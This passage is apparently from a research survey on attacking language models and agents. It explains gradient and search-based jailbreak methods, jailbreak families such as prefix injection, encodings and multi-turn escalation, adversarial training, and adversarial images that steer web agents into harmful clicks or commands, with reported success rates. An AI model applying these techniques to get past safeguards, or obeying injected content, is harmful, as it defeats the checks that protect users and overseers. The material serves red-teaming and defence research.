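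This test used string matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists 29 such phrases, including "I cannot" and "illegal". A reply that opens with agreement and then says nothing harmful passes this test. GBDA scored 40% even though it barely managed to make the target opening probable in the same experiments, which is a reason for caution about the scores. The results support the claim that PGD can match GCG in much less time, but they are weak evidence of how often either attack produced a harmful answer.

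Geisler and colleagues did not test any deployed assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The attack needs the model's weights, so they could not have applied it to those systems directly.

### Exponentiated gradient descent

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, kept the mixtures of tokens but changed the update. Their method multiplies each weight by a positive number instead of adding something to it:

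new weight = old weight × e^(−η × gradient) / total

Here η is the step size, and the total is the sum of the new weights before the division. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient is (1, −1, 0) and η is 0.5. Multiplying gives (0.303, 0.495, 0.200), and dividing by the total gives about (0.30, 0.50, 0.20). The weights can't become negative, and the division makes them add up to 1, so the method doesn't need the sorting and subtraction of the simplex projection. The method also can't reduce a weight to exactly zero. Biswas and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that favours mixtures dominated by one token.

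They tested four attacks on 200 harmful requests, 50 from each of four public collections. An attack succeeded if a judge based on Llama 3 classified the reply as harmful and a second model scored its harm above 5. For the embedding-space attack, they used Schwinn and colleagues' method and rounded each final embedding to the nearest token.

| Model | GCG | PGD | Embedding attack, rounded | Exponentiated gradient |
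|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT-7B | 43.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 45.5% |

The new method had the highest rate on every model and took the least time for a given number of steps. But it beat GCG by only five or six requests on Falcon and MPT, and under a stricter threshold, a harm score of 10, GCG did better on MPT (42.0% against 39.0%). The comparison with PGD is less certain. Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version of PGD because the original code was not public, and they gave every attack the same number of steps. Equal step counts remove PGD's main advantage over GCG, which is that PGD can take many more steps in the same time.

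In the follow-up *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) optimised one suffix for all 50 requests in each collection. Overall success ranged from 12.5% on Llama-2 to 52.0% on Mistral. On Vicuna, the shared suffixes succeeded 37.5% of the time, more often than a separate suffix for each request. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they didn't test the suffixes on new requests, only on the ones used to find them, so the figures don't show how well the suffixes would work on other requests.

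### Using the judge inside the attack

A faster search doesn't help if the loss aims at the wrong thing. In their 2025 paper, Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with a score for the model's actual answers. At each step, the attack collects up to four answers to the current text and asks a judge model how harmful each one is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then changes the text so that answers with high scores become more likely and answers with low scores less likely. The name REINFORCE comes from an older algorithm for learning from rewards, which supplies the gradient:

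Σᵢ (Rᵢ − average score of the other answers) × ∇ log p(answer i | text)

Rᵢ is the judge's score for answer i. If four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has a factor of 0.8 and each of the others about −0.27, so the attack tries to make the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities that an answer is harmful, improving this objective raises the probability of a harmful answer.

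Early in an attack, a well-trained model may refuse every time, and the scores then give almost no information about what to change. One of the four answers is therefore the usual compliant opening, which serves as a starting hint. The others are a random answer, the model's most likely answer and, once the attack has produced any harmful answers, the most likely of those.

Geisler and colleagues ran GCG and PGD with both objectives on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that comes with a judge model. They used that judge, which is based on Llama 2 13B, to determine which attacks succeeded.

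| Model | GCG, compliant opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, compliant opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The GCG version used the same judge during the attack and for the final count, so some of its successes might exploit the judge's mistakes. The PGD version used a different judge during the attack, based on Mistral 7B, and still gained at least 12 percentage points on three of the five models. The judge's mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

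The new objective also worked better against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Against Llama 3 8B with this defence, GCG succeeded 2% of the time with the compliant opening and 23% with REINFORCE. The 50% figure in the paper's summary comes from an easier test, which used only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already worked and started from the harmful answers that attack had obtained.

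One experiment on Llama 3 8B suggests that the choice of objective can matter more than the gradient. Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random swaps and used the REINFORCE objective only to choose among them. This variant beat ordinary GCG, which uses the gradient to propose swaps and chooses the one that makes the compliant opening most likely. Random proposals did worse than gradient-based ones when the rule for choosing was the same, so the gradient does help.

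### Predicting the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (May 2026), Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues tried to avoid the backward pass normally needed to compute a gradient. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the numbers in one of the model's intermediate layers. The attack runs the model only as far as that layer, applies the formula and changes the embeddings in the predicted direction.

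The main result is that attacks using a predicted gradient produce successes faster than attacks using the exact one. On HarmBench requests that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, refused without an attack, a one-step embedding attack succeeded 12.6% of the time with the exact gradient and 6.8% with the predicted one. But attempts with the predicted gradient were so much faster that the number of successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. The approach suits someone who wants many adversarial inputs and doesn't need one for every request.

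Predicting gradients with a formula is less suitable for finding out whether a particular request can get through. Ten steps of PGD on the embeddings succeeded 35.6% of the time with exact gradients and 3.9% with predicted ones, probably because the errors build up from step to step. The formula also needs refitting for each new model or type of request. In one case, fitting took 160 to 260 seconds, and the attacker made up that time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks. On a second collection of requests, JailbreakBench, the one-step attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22.0% with exact gradients to 4.0% with predicted ones.

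Predicted gradients worked better in GCG, where they only shortlist tokens and the attack still tests each swap on the model. Replacing exact gradients with predicted ones changed GCG's success rate on HarmBench from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama-2-7B, and from 5.0% to 4.4% on Qwen3-4B. Where the attacks worked at all, the predicted version produced at least twice as many successes per second. Like the experiment with random swaps, this suggests that GCG can work with a poor gradient because it tests every swap.

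The low rates on Qwen3-4B don't show that the model resists gradient attacks in general, because each GCG attack ran for only about ten seconds and used far less computing than Zou and colleagues did.

### Training language models against embedding attacks

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every batch of training examples, so the compute each attack takes matters. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, used GCG. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, calculated that R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial example, compared with 20 for ten steps of an embedding-space attack.

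Their method, continuous adversarial training, follows the min-max scheme used for image classifiers. For each harmful request, the attack looks for a change δ to the embeddings, within a limit of ε, that makes a harmful reply as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first two terms teach the model to refuse under attack. The last term is needed to keep the model useful, because a model that refused everything would satisfy the first two. A variant called CAPO leaves out the ordinary requests and instead penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

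Xhonneux and colleagues then attacked the trained models with real text, using 40 HarmBench requests. GCG and two methods that search for jailbreak prompts, AutoDAN and PAIR, failed against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO. With only 40 requests, the true success rate could still be several percent. PAIR still often succeeded against two other models trained with the standard method. As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same training on Gemma without the embedding attacks. Robustness did not improve, which is good evidence that the attacks caused the improvement in the main experiment.

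It isn't obvious that this should work. The permitted changes were only 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, usually far too small to turn one token into another. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation from a simplified model that learns to predict numbers from examples in its prompt. They prove that the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

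(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The attacker may change M of the N examples by up to ρ each, and the σᵢ measure how strongly the embedding step stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε in training makes the bound smaller, so practice against changed embeddings can protect against changed inputs. The proof covers a single-layer linear model, and it limits the worst case without predicting the actual error. It makes the transfer from embeddings to text plausible but doesn't establish it for a real language model.

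Fu and Wang also measured the effect on six open models. They used 100 harmful requests, tried each attack prompt five times and scored the replies with HarmBench's judge. To measure usefulness, they had another model compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Model | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
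|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

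The training reduced the success of both attacks on every model, but all six models also became less useful. Mistral had one of the lowest GCG success rates after training and by far the lowest win rate. Fu and Wang tried to reduce this trade-off by adding a penalty that keeps the σᵢ close to one another. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate rose to 65.1% and GCG succeeded 16.4% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell further, to 29.7%.

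Some of the lost usefulness comes from models learning the wrong cue. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that trained models often refused any command phrased in that style. The model trained with R2D2 refused a blunt request for a story but answered a polite request for dangerous instructions. Standard tests of knowledge can miss this because they often leave out the formatting that marks text as a conversation, and the models refused much less without it.

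The attacks in these tests were also weaker than the best available. Fu and Wang used six attacks, none of which used the REINFORCE objective that raised GCG's success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The success rates after training may therefore understate how often a determined attacker with the weights could succeed.

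## How do jailbreak prompts work, and how are they found without gradients?

Someone who wants the shopping agent to send a false injury claim usually can't access the model's weights, so they can't use PGD or GCG. They can still use a jailbreak prompt, which requires only a text box. Jailbreak prompts exploit gaps in refusal training, the stage at which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on an enormous collection of writing (pretraining), and it has learned to follow instructions. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains jailbreaks by two mismatches between refusal training and this earlier training.

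### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

A model trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests can't always do all three. Wei and colleagues called this problem competing objectives and built attacks that force the model to choose. In prefix injection, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a harmless, cheerful phrase. This produces the same kind of compliant opening that GCG optimizes for, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows one. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

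Each attack had a control that kept its form but removed the conflict. On 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded 22% of the time, but only 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Refusal suppression succeeded 25% of the time, but never when the rules were reversed. The differences are only five and eight requests, but both are in the direction the explanation predicts.

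The other mismatch, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, but its refusal training probably included no harmful requests in that form. A Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the question.

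Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself fix either weakness. Refusal training typically penalises a model for drifting too far from its pretrained behaviour, so the conflict between objectives remains at any size. More capable models can also process more kinds of text, and refusal training has to cover each one. They argued that a safety filter should be about as capable as the model it protects, because a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

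Combining simple attacks worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and at least one of the 28 attacks worked for every request on each model. On 317 further requests not used to design the attacks, at least one of the best attacks worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. These figures count any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Both models are long out of date, but the explanation is still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

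### What researchers later found inside the models

Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. Researchers have since studied refusal in open models by examining activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. According to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in these numbers controls much of a model's refusal behaviour, and that adversarial suffixes suppress it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one such direction sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) in four models, and that jailbreak prompts weaken the same direction. Other researchers have found several refusal directions, but removing one was still enough to disable refusal, so a prompt doesn't have to change much inside a model to get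 past its refusals.

The main revision is that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. *HARC* (2026) measured a harm signal and a refusal signal while models read three kinds of jailbreak:

| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | intact | suppressed |
| CodeAttack, which presents the request as code | suppressed | suppressed |
| PAIR, which uses another model to rewrite the request | suppressed | active |

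The DAN result fits competing objectives, since the model detects the harm and complies anyway. CodeAttack looks more like mismatched generalization, because the model processes the request much as it would a harmless one. PAIR doesn't fit either category neatly. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again as the model wrote its answer, but too late to stop the answer.

Research on prefilling also directly supports the idea behind prefix injection. Some services allow prefilling, in which the user writes the first words of the model's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a short, compliant prefill reduced refusal to chance, although the model's activations still represented the requests as harmful. It attributes the effect to the model's general tendency to continue existing text, not to a specific suppression of safety. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites a finding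 by Deng and colleagues that model components that promote continuing the text compete with others that promote safety.

### Four families of jailbreak

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which changing the wording or setting changes the model's response even though the harmful intent stays the same. The main families of jailbreak differ in what they change.

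**Reframing** places the request in a story, lesson, role or professional task, where answering might seem appropriate. It exploits the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions. Developers can train against particular framings, but the model may then refuse harmless requests too. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. It remained vulnerable to other attacks.

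**Unfamiliar encodings** use ciphers, altered spelling, split words or another language to make a request look less like the examples in refusal training. The target model must still be able to decode the text. When Wei and colleagues used ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, 62% of GPT-4's replies were too garbled or off-topic to classify.

**Long contexts** let an attacker exploit a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The attacker can fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the model may continue the pattern. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) cites work by Anil and colleagues showing that the effect of adding examples follows a predictable trend. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that R2D2, the model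 trained to resist GCG, was particularly sensitive to prompts containing an example to imitate.

**Pressure over several turns** spreads the request across a conversation in which no single message looks very harmful. The 2024 paper *Great, Now Write an Article About That* introduced one such attack, called Crescendo. It starts with an innocent question on a related topic, then repeatedly asks the model to build on its own last answer. The paper compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

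*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that a full Crescendo conversation tends to keep the model's activations in a region associated with harmless requests. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs for a harmful answer but still represents that answer as benign. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for why Crescendo works. It would also explain why Crescendo succeeds against circuit breakers, since the activations it produces differ from those of single-turn attacks.

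Attackers can combine these families. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a method that writes a fake conversation and sends it in one message, so the attacker gets the benefit of gradual escalation without persuading the target at each step.

### The search loop

People discovered many early jailbreaks by trial and error. Automated methods do the same thing systematically, and Nasr and colleagues describe them all as one loop with four steps:

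1. Propose one or more prompts.
2. Score the target's responses.
3. Select the most promising prompts.
4. Update the method for making proposals, then repeat.

GCG fits this description and uses the gradient to help choose proposals. Without gradients, the attacker needs another way to generate proposals and to tell which failed attempts came close to working.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, a method that uses a language model to write jailbreak prompts. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model assesses whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker uses the full history of prompts, answers and verdicts to suggest an improvement and write a new prompt. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate searches of up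 to three attempts each, because starting from many different ideas worked better than refining a few at length.

In tests on 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.1. These results depend partly on the judge, Llama Guard, which Chao and colleagues chose because it rarely labelled harmless answers as jailbreaks (7% of them in a check against human experts). But it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so the search may have continued past some prompts that had already worked.

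*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added branching and pruning to PAIR. The resulting method, TAP, writes several variations of each prompt and discards the unpromising ones before sending any to the target. It then branches again from the prompts whose answers scored highest. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 for PAIR. Success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% without branching, while removing pruning changed success by at most 12 percentage points but nearly doubled the number of queries.

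Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search guided by the target's output probabilities. They combined a hand-written template with a 25-token suffix. At each step, their program randomly changed a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and kept the change if it made the target more likely to begin its reply with a word such as "Sure", even if the visible reply was still a refusal.

The starting point of the random search also mattered. On Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked, and adding random search raised the success rate to 50% across 50 requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues then started the search for harder requests from suffixes that had worked on easier ones, which raised the rate to 100%. This search was impossible on Claude models because their token probabilities were not available, so the attackers used prefilling instead.

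*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests random variations of a request without using earlier answers to choose the next one. A program scrambles letters, changes capitals at random and adds small typing errors, then sends the altered request and checks the answer. It repeats this with new random changes until one works or it reaches a limit of N attempts. With N = 10,000, it succeeded on 78% of 159 requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% with GPT-4o. With N = 100, it succeeded on 41% and about 50%, respectively.

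Best-of-N depends partly on chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, they worked only about 20% of the time. But the alterations also help, since over 500 attempts the altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the unaltered request. More attempts raise the ASR, although *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the formula Hughes and colleagues fitted to the increase. Best-of-N also combines well with other methods. Adding a long context full of examples cut the attempts needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

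**Genetic search** keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones from the best. *AutoDAN* (2023) scores each prompt by how likely it makes a compliant reply. The highest-scoring prompts pass unchanged to the next round. The method swaps sentences among the others, and a language model rewords some of the results so they still read naturally. The default settings described in *CRaFT* (2026) use 16 prompts over 100 rounds, or up to 1,600 prompts to score. *GPTFUZZER* (2023) also has a language model reword and combine prompts, but it works on reusable templates into which an attacker can insert any request.

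**Reinforcement learning** changes the attacker model's weights to make it better at writing jailbreaks. The model writes a group of prompts, a judge scores the target's answers, and training makes the higher-scoring prompts more likely. The attacker learns only from score differences within the group, so it can learn from a single prompt that scores 80 while the other 63 score 0. Against a well-trained target, however, all 64 prompts score 0 nearly every time, and the attacker learns nothing.

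Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, dealt with this by starting on an easier target. They trained a small set of changes ΔW that stopped the target from refusing, then gave it the weights

W = W₀ + αΔW

where W₀ stands for the original weights. At α = 1 the target rarely refuses. Each time the attacker's average score reaches a threshold, the program lowers α, until at α = 0 the attacker faces the original model. The final attack needs only the text box, but training it this way requires the target's weights.

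Burzyński and colleagues tested the method on two open models with requests about chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs. They picked requests on which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed thousands of times. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 tests, though the rate ranged from under 1% to 61%. Reinforcement learning without the curriculum succeeded in only one of the 12. Thousands of failed attempts on a request therefore did not show that a better search would also fail.

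The curriculum lost its lead when one attacker trained on eight requests at once. Burzyński and colleagues compared the curriculum with an older method that also samples answers from a weakened target, but adjusts the reward for how likely the original target was to give the same answer. On 39 new requests, the older method succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma 4 31B, compared with 44.2% for the curriculum and 7.0% for direct training. On the other model, gpt-oss-120b, direct training reached 56.4%, possibly because the attacker learned from its successes on easier requests how to approach harder ones.

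The methods need very different kinds of access and numbers of calls to the target:

| Method | Access | Feedback | Calls to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | text replies | judge's verdict and the reply itself | at most 90 per request; 10 to 56 on average per success |
| TAP | text replies | judge's scores | often under 30 per request |
| Random search | token probabilities | probability of a compliant first word | up to 10,000 per run, usually one run |
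| Best-of-N | text replies | judge's verdict | up to 10,000 per request; often under 100 |
| AutoDAN | token probabilities | probability of a compliant reply | up to 1,600 per request |
| Reinforcement learning with a curriculum | weights during training | judge's score from 0 to 100 | 64 per training step on a single request |

GCG, by comparison, runs the target about 256,000 times for each request. The figures come from different targets and judges, so they give the scale of each search but don't establish which method is best.

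### People against automated attacks

People can run the same loop, reading each reply and deciding what to try next. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks, including PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG. The targets were versions of Llama 3 8B with different defences, and the test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each tester saw only text replies and had up to 30 minutes per request, with no limit on messages. Up to three people could try the same request. Human reviewers and a judge model then checked the successes.

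| Defence | People | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Latent adversarial training, which trains against altered activations | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

People also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, a closed system whose developers had reported that no automated attacks succeeded. That comparison is weaker because Li and colleagues did not run the automated attacks themselves.

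The results showed that these defences were much weaker than their published scores implied. Li and colleagues warned against comparing the human and automated figures directly. The human testers could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to work in a single message, and more than 91% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. The study did not test people limited to one message or programs allowed several, so it did not establish that people are better attackers than programs. The advantage could have come from the human testers, the longer conversations or both.

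One published dataset of successful attacks contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about five per conversation. Testers labelled each conversation with its main tactic, such as hiding the request among harmless text or spreading it over several innocent-looking turns. The dataset leaves out failed attempts and the models' replies, so it isn't enough to calculate a success rate. The messages are also fixed, and testers wrote some of them in response to what particular models said in 2024. A newer model might reply differently at the second turn, and the third message would then make little sense.

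### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden draft before replying, can now conduct such conversations on their own. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four of them a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion, then let them talk to nine target models for ten turns without further help. The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in about 85% of cases and presented the request as educational or as research in about 69%.

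The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61.43%, and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.86%, or two requests. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave such an answer more than 4.28% of the time, so the conversations made a large difference. Three judge models scored the answers, and their agreement was only moderate by one of the two measures in the 2025 preprint.

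It is less certain whether reasoning itself made the difference. As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the requests, and only four of 900 replies received the highest harm score. They concluded that reasoning was essential, but they tested only one non-reasoning attacker. Reasoning was also not sufficient, because Qwen3 235B, one of the four reasoning attackers, succeeded on only 12.86% of requests. It often revealed its planned tactics to the target, and sometimes abandoned the attacker role and began defending against the jailbreak.

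*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model that OpenAI trained specifically to find attacks, mainly prompt injections but also jailbreaks. The model can write and run code, save drafts of an attack, and test them on the target before submitting one. After a test, it may see the target's full response, token probabilities and comments from judge models. Testing seems to help because the attacker can learn from each attempt. In an experiment with an earlier, untrained attacker, learning from each attempt led to more successes than making the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

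GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and defenders train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against many different defenders encouraged it to look for weaknesses specific to each one. Attacks that worked against one model often failed on others.

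For jailbreaks, the reward depends on how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful possible answer. An attacker trained on this score may learn to raise it without finding a real weakness. Wallace and colleagues therefore reject any attack that already contains the forbidden material and only has the target translate it or change it in a similar way. They also reject any attack that does not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

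## Can an altered image make an agent take a harmful action?

A seller who can't type a jailbreak prompt into an agent can still reach it through a product photo if the agent reads web pages as screenshots. In tests, slightly altered images have led research agents to click the attacker's product and even to run commands that copied private files. Success rates have been highest when the attacker had the model's weights.

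### Why images suit gradient attacks

Gradient attacks on text must produce real tokens, which makes the search slow. Each colour value in an image has 256 possible levels, which is close enough to continuous for PGD to work much as it does on a classifier. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes adversarial images as "orders of magnitude simpler to create" than adversarial text. Its attack ran PGD from an image of random pixels, using gradients computed through the whole model, from the output probabilities back to the pixels.

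*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compared text and image attacks with the same harmful target. The text attack used 12 times as much computation and did not have to be inconspicuous, but it lowered the loss less than an image attack limited to ε = 16/255. The paper cautioned that better search methods for text might narrow this gap, and researchers have since developed faster ones.

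Images also work well for outside attackers, because online shops let sellers upload photos and a filter that looks for suspicious text won't detect altered pixels.

### From the photo to the click

The seller's photo has to survive all four steps of the agent loop. During observation, the browser may shrink it to a thumbnail and surround it with other products. Many agents then use a screen parser, a program that draws numbered boxes around the clickable parts of the page and lists them as text. The agent also resizes the screenshot to fit the model. Any of these changes could spoil the photo's calculated pattern of pixels.

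Next, the model has to write a valid command that does what the attacker wants. If the model writes "click 7" but the 90-dollar kettle is number 9, the attack fails even though the photo changed the model's answer.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) adapted PGD to these conditions for agents that operate a whole computer. Their attacker controls one region of the screen, such as a desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post. After each gradient step, the attack removes any change outside the region, rounds the pixels to whole numbers and clips the changes to ε.

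The screen parser and the resizing step are obstacles because gradients can't always pass through them. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser first and optimised the image on the annotated screenshot it produced. They chose a region that no numbered box crossed and required the altered image to leave the parser's output unchanged. They replaced the resizing step with an approximation that has gradients. The target text was a complete harmful program in the format the agent executes. They report that the images also worked with user requests and screen layouts not used in the optimisation.

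### Early attacks through the captioner

An attacker can sometimes avoid the main model's defences by attacking a weaker component. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 200 tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. Each task combined a user's goal with an attacker's goal, such as making the agent misreport a price or add the attacker's item to the cart. A script checked the final state of the site or the agent's answer.

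Some of the agents used a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Wu and colleagues had the captioner's weights, so they used PGD to alter an image until the captioner wrote text of their choice instead of a description. The altered image covered less than 5% of the page, but the attack succeeded on up to 67% of tasks with GPT-4V as the main model and on 31% with GPT-4o. Both were closed models, and the attack didn't need their weights.

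With GPT-4o, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, so most of the failed attacks failed after the captioning step. In effect, the altered photo was a prompt injection. Text placed directly in a listing succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-4o, not much more often than the photo. Wu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give untrusted text less authority, but they did not test this.

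The attack was much weaker without an open captioner. Wu and colleagues instead optimised the photo on four versions of CLIP, an open model that represents images and text so that they can be compared. These photos succeeded 19% of the time when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and 10% when the agent used only the screenshot. The photo's small size was probably one reason for the low success rates. In a simulation, success rose from 29% with a 128-pixel image on a 2,048-pixel screenshot to 55% with a 256-pixel image on a 512-pixel screenshot. Adding text that described the original picture lowered these rates to 13% and 38%.

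The rates also apply only when the agent sees the altered photo. Every test started on a page that contained it, and Wu and colleagues selected tasks that their best agent could complete without an attack.

### When extra checks help the attacker

Developers often give agents extra computation to improve their decisions. Wu and colleagues tested two such methods with GPT-4o and the open captioner. In reflection, an evaluator model reviews the agent's work and writes advice for a second attempt if it finds a problem. In tree search, the agent proposes several actions and a scoring model helps choose among them. Without either method, the attack succeeded on 31% of tasks.

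| Added method | Only the main model attacked | Main model and checker attacked | Only the checker attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Tree search | 26% | 38% | 8% |

Both methods helped when the checking model received a correct caption, and both made the agent easier to attack when that model received the attacker's caption. A misled evaluator accepted more of the harmful attempts, rejected some good ones, and wrote advice that steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. The changes from 31% amount to only 10 to 14 of the 200 tasks, so their size is uncertain. The results with an attacked checking model are more relevant to real use, because a model that checks the same page will normally receive the same photo.

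Wu and colleagues also tried several defences. Telling the model to trust images over text and ignore injected instructions did not help, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the page's text lowered the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. The rate fell almost to zero when the main model captioned every image separately and overruled the open captioner if their captions disagreed, but this needed many more model calls, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images. The attacker could also switch to the photos optimised on CLIP, which had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions.

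### From harmful text to a changed computer

A model can write a harmful command that never runs. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) therefore measured success at three points: whether the model produced the target text, whether the parser accepted the intended action, and whether the computer changed as the attacker wanted. The tests ran on isolated virtual machines.

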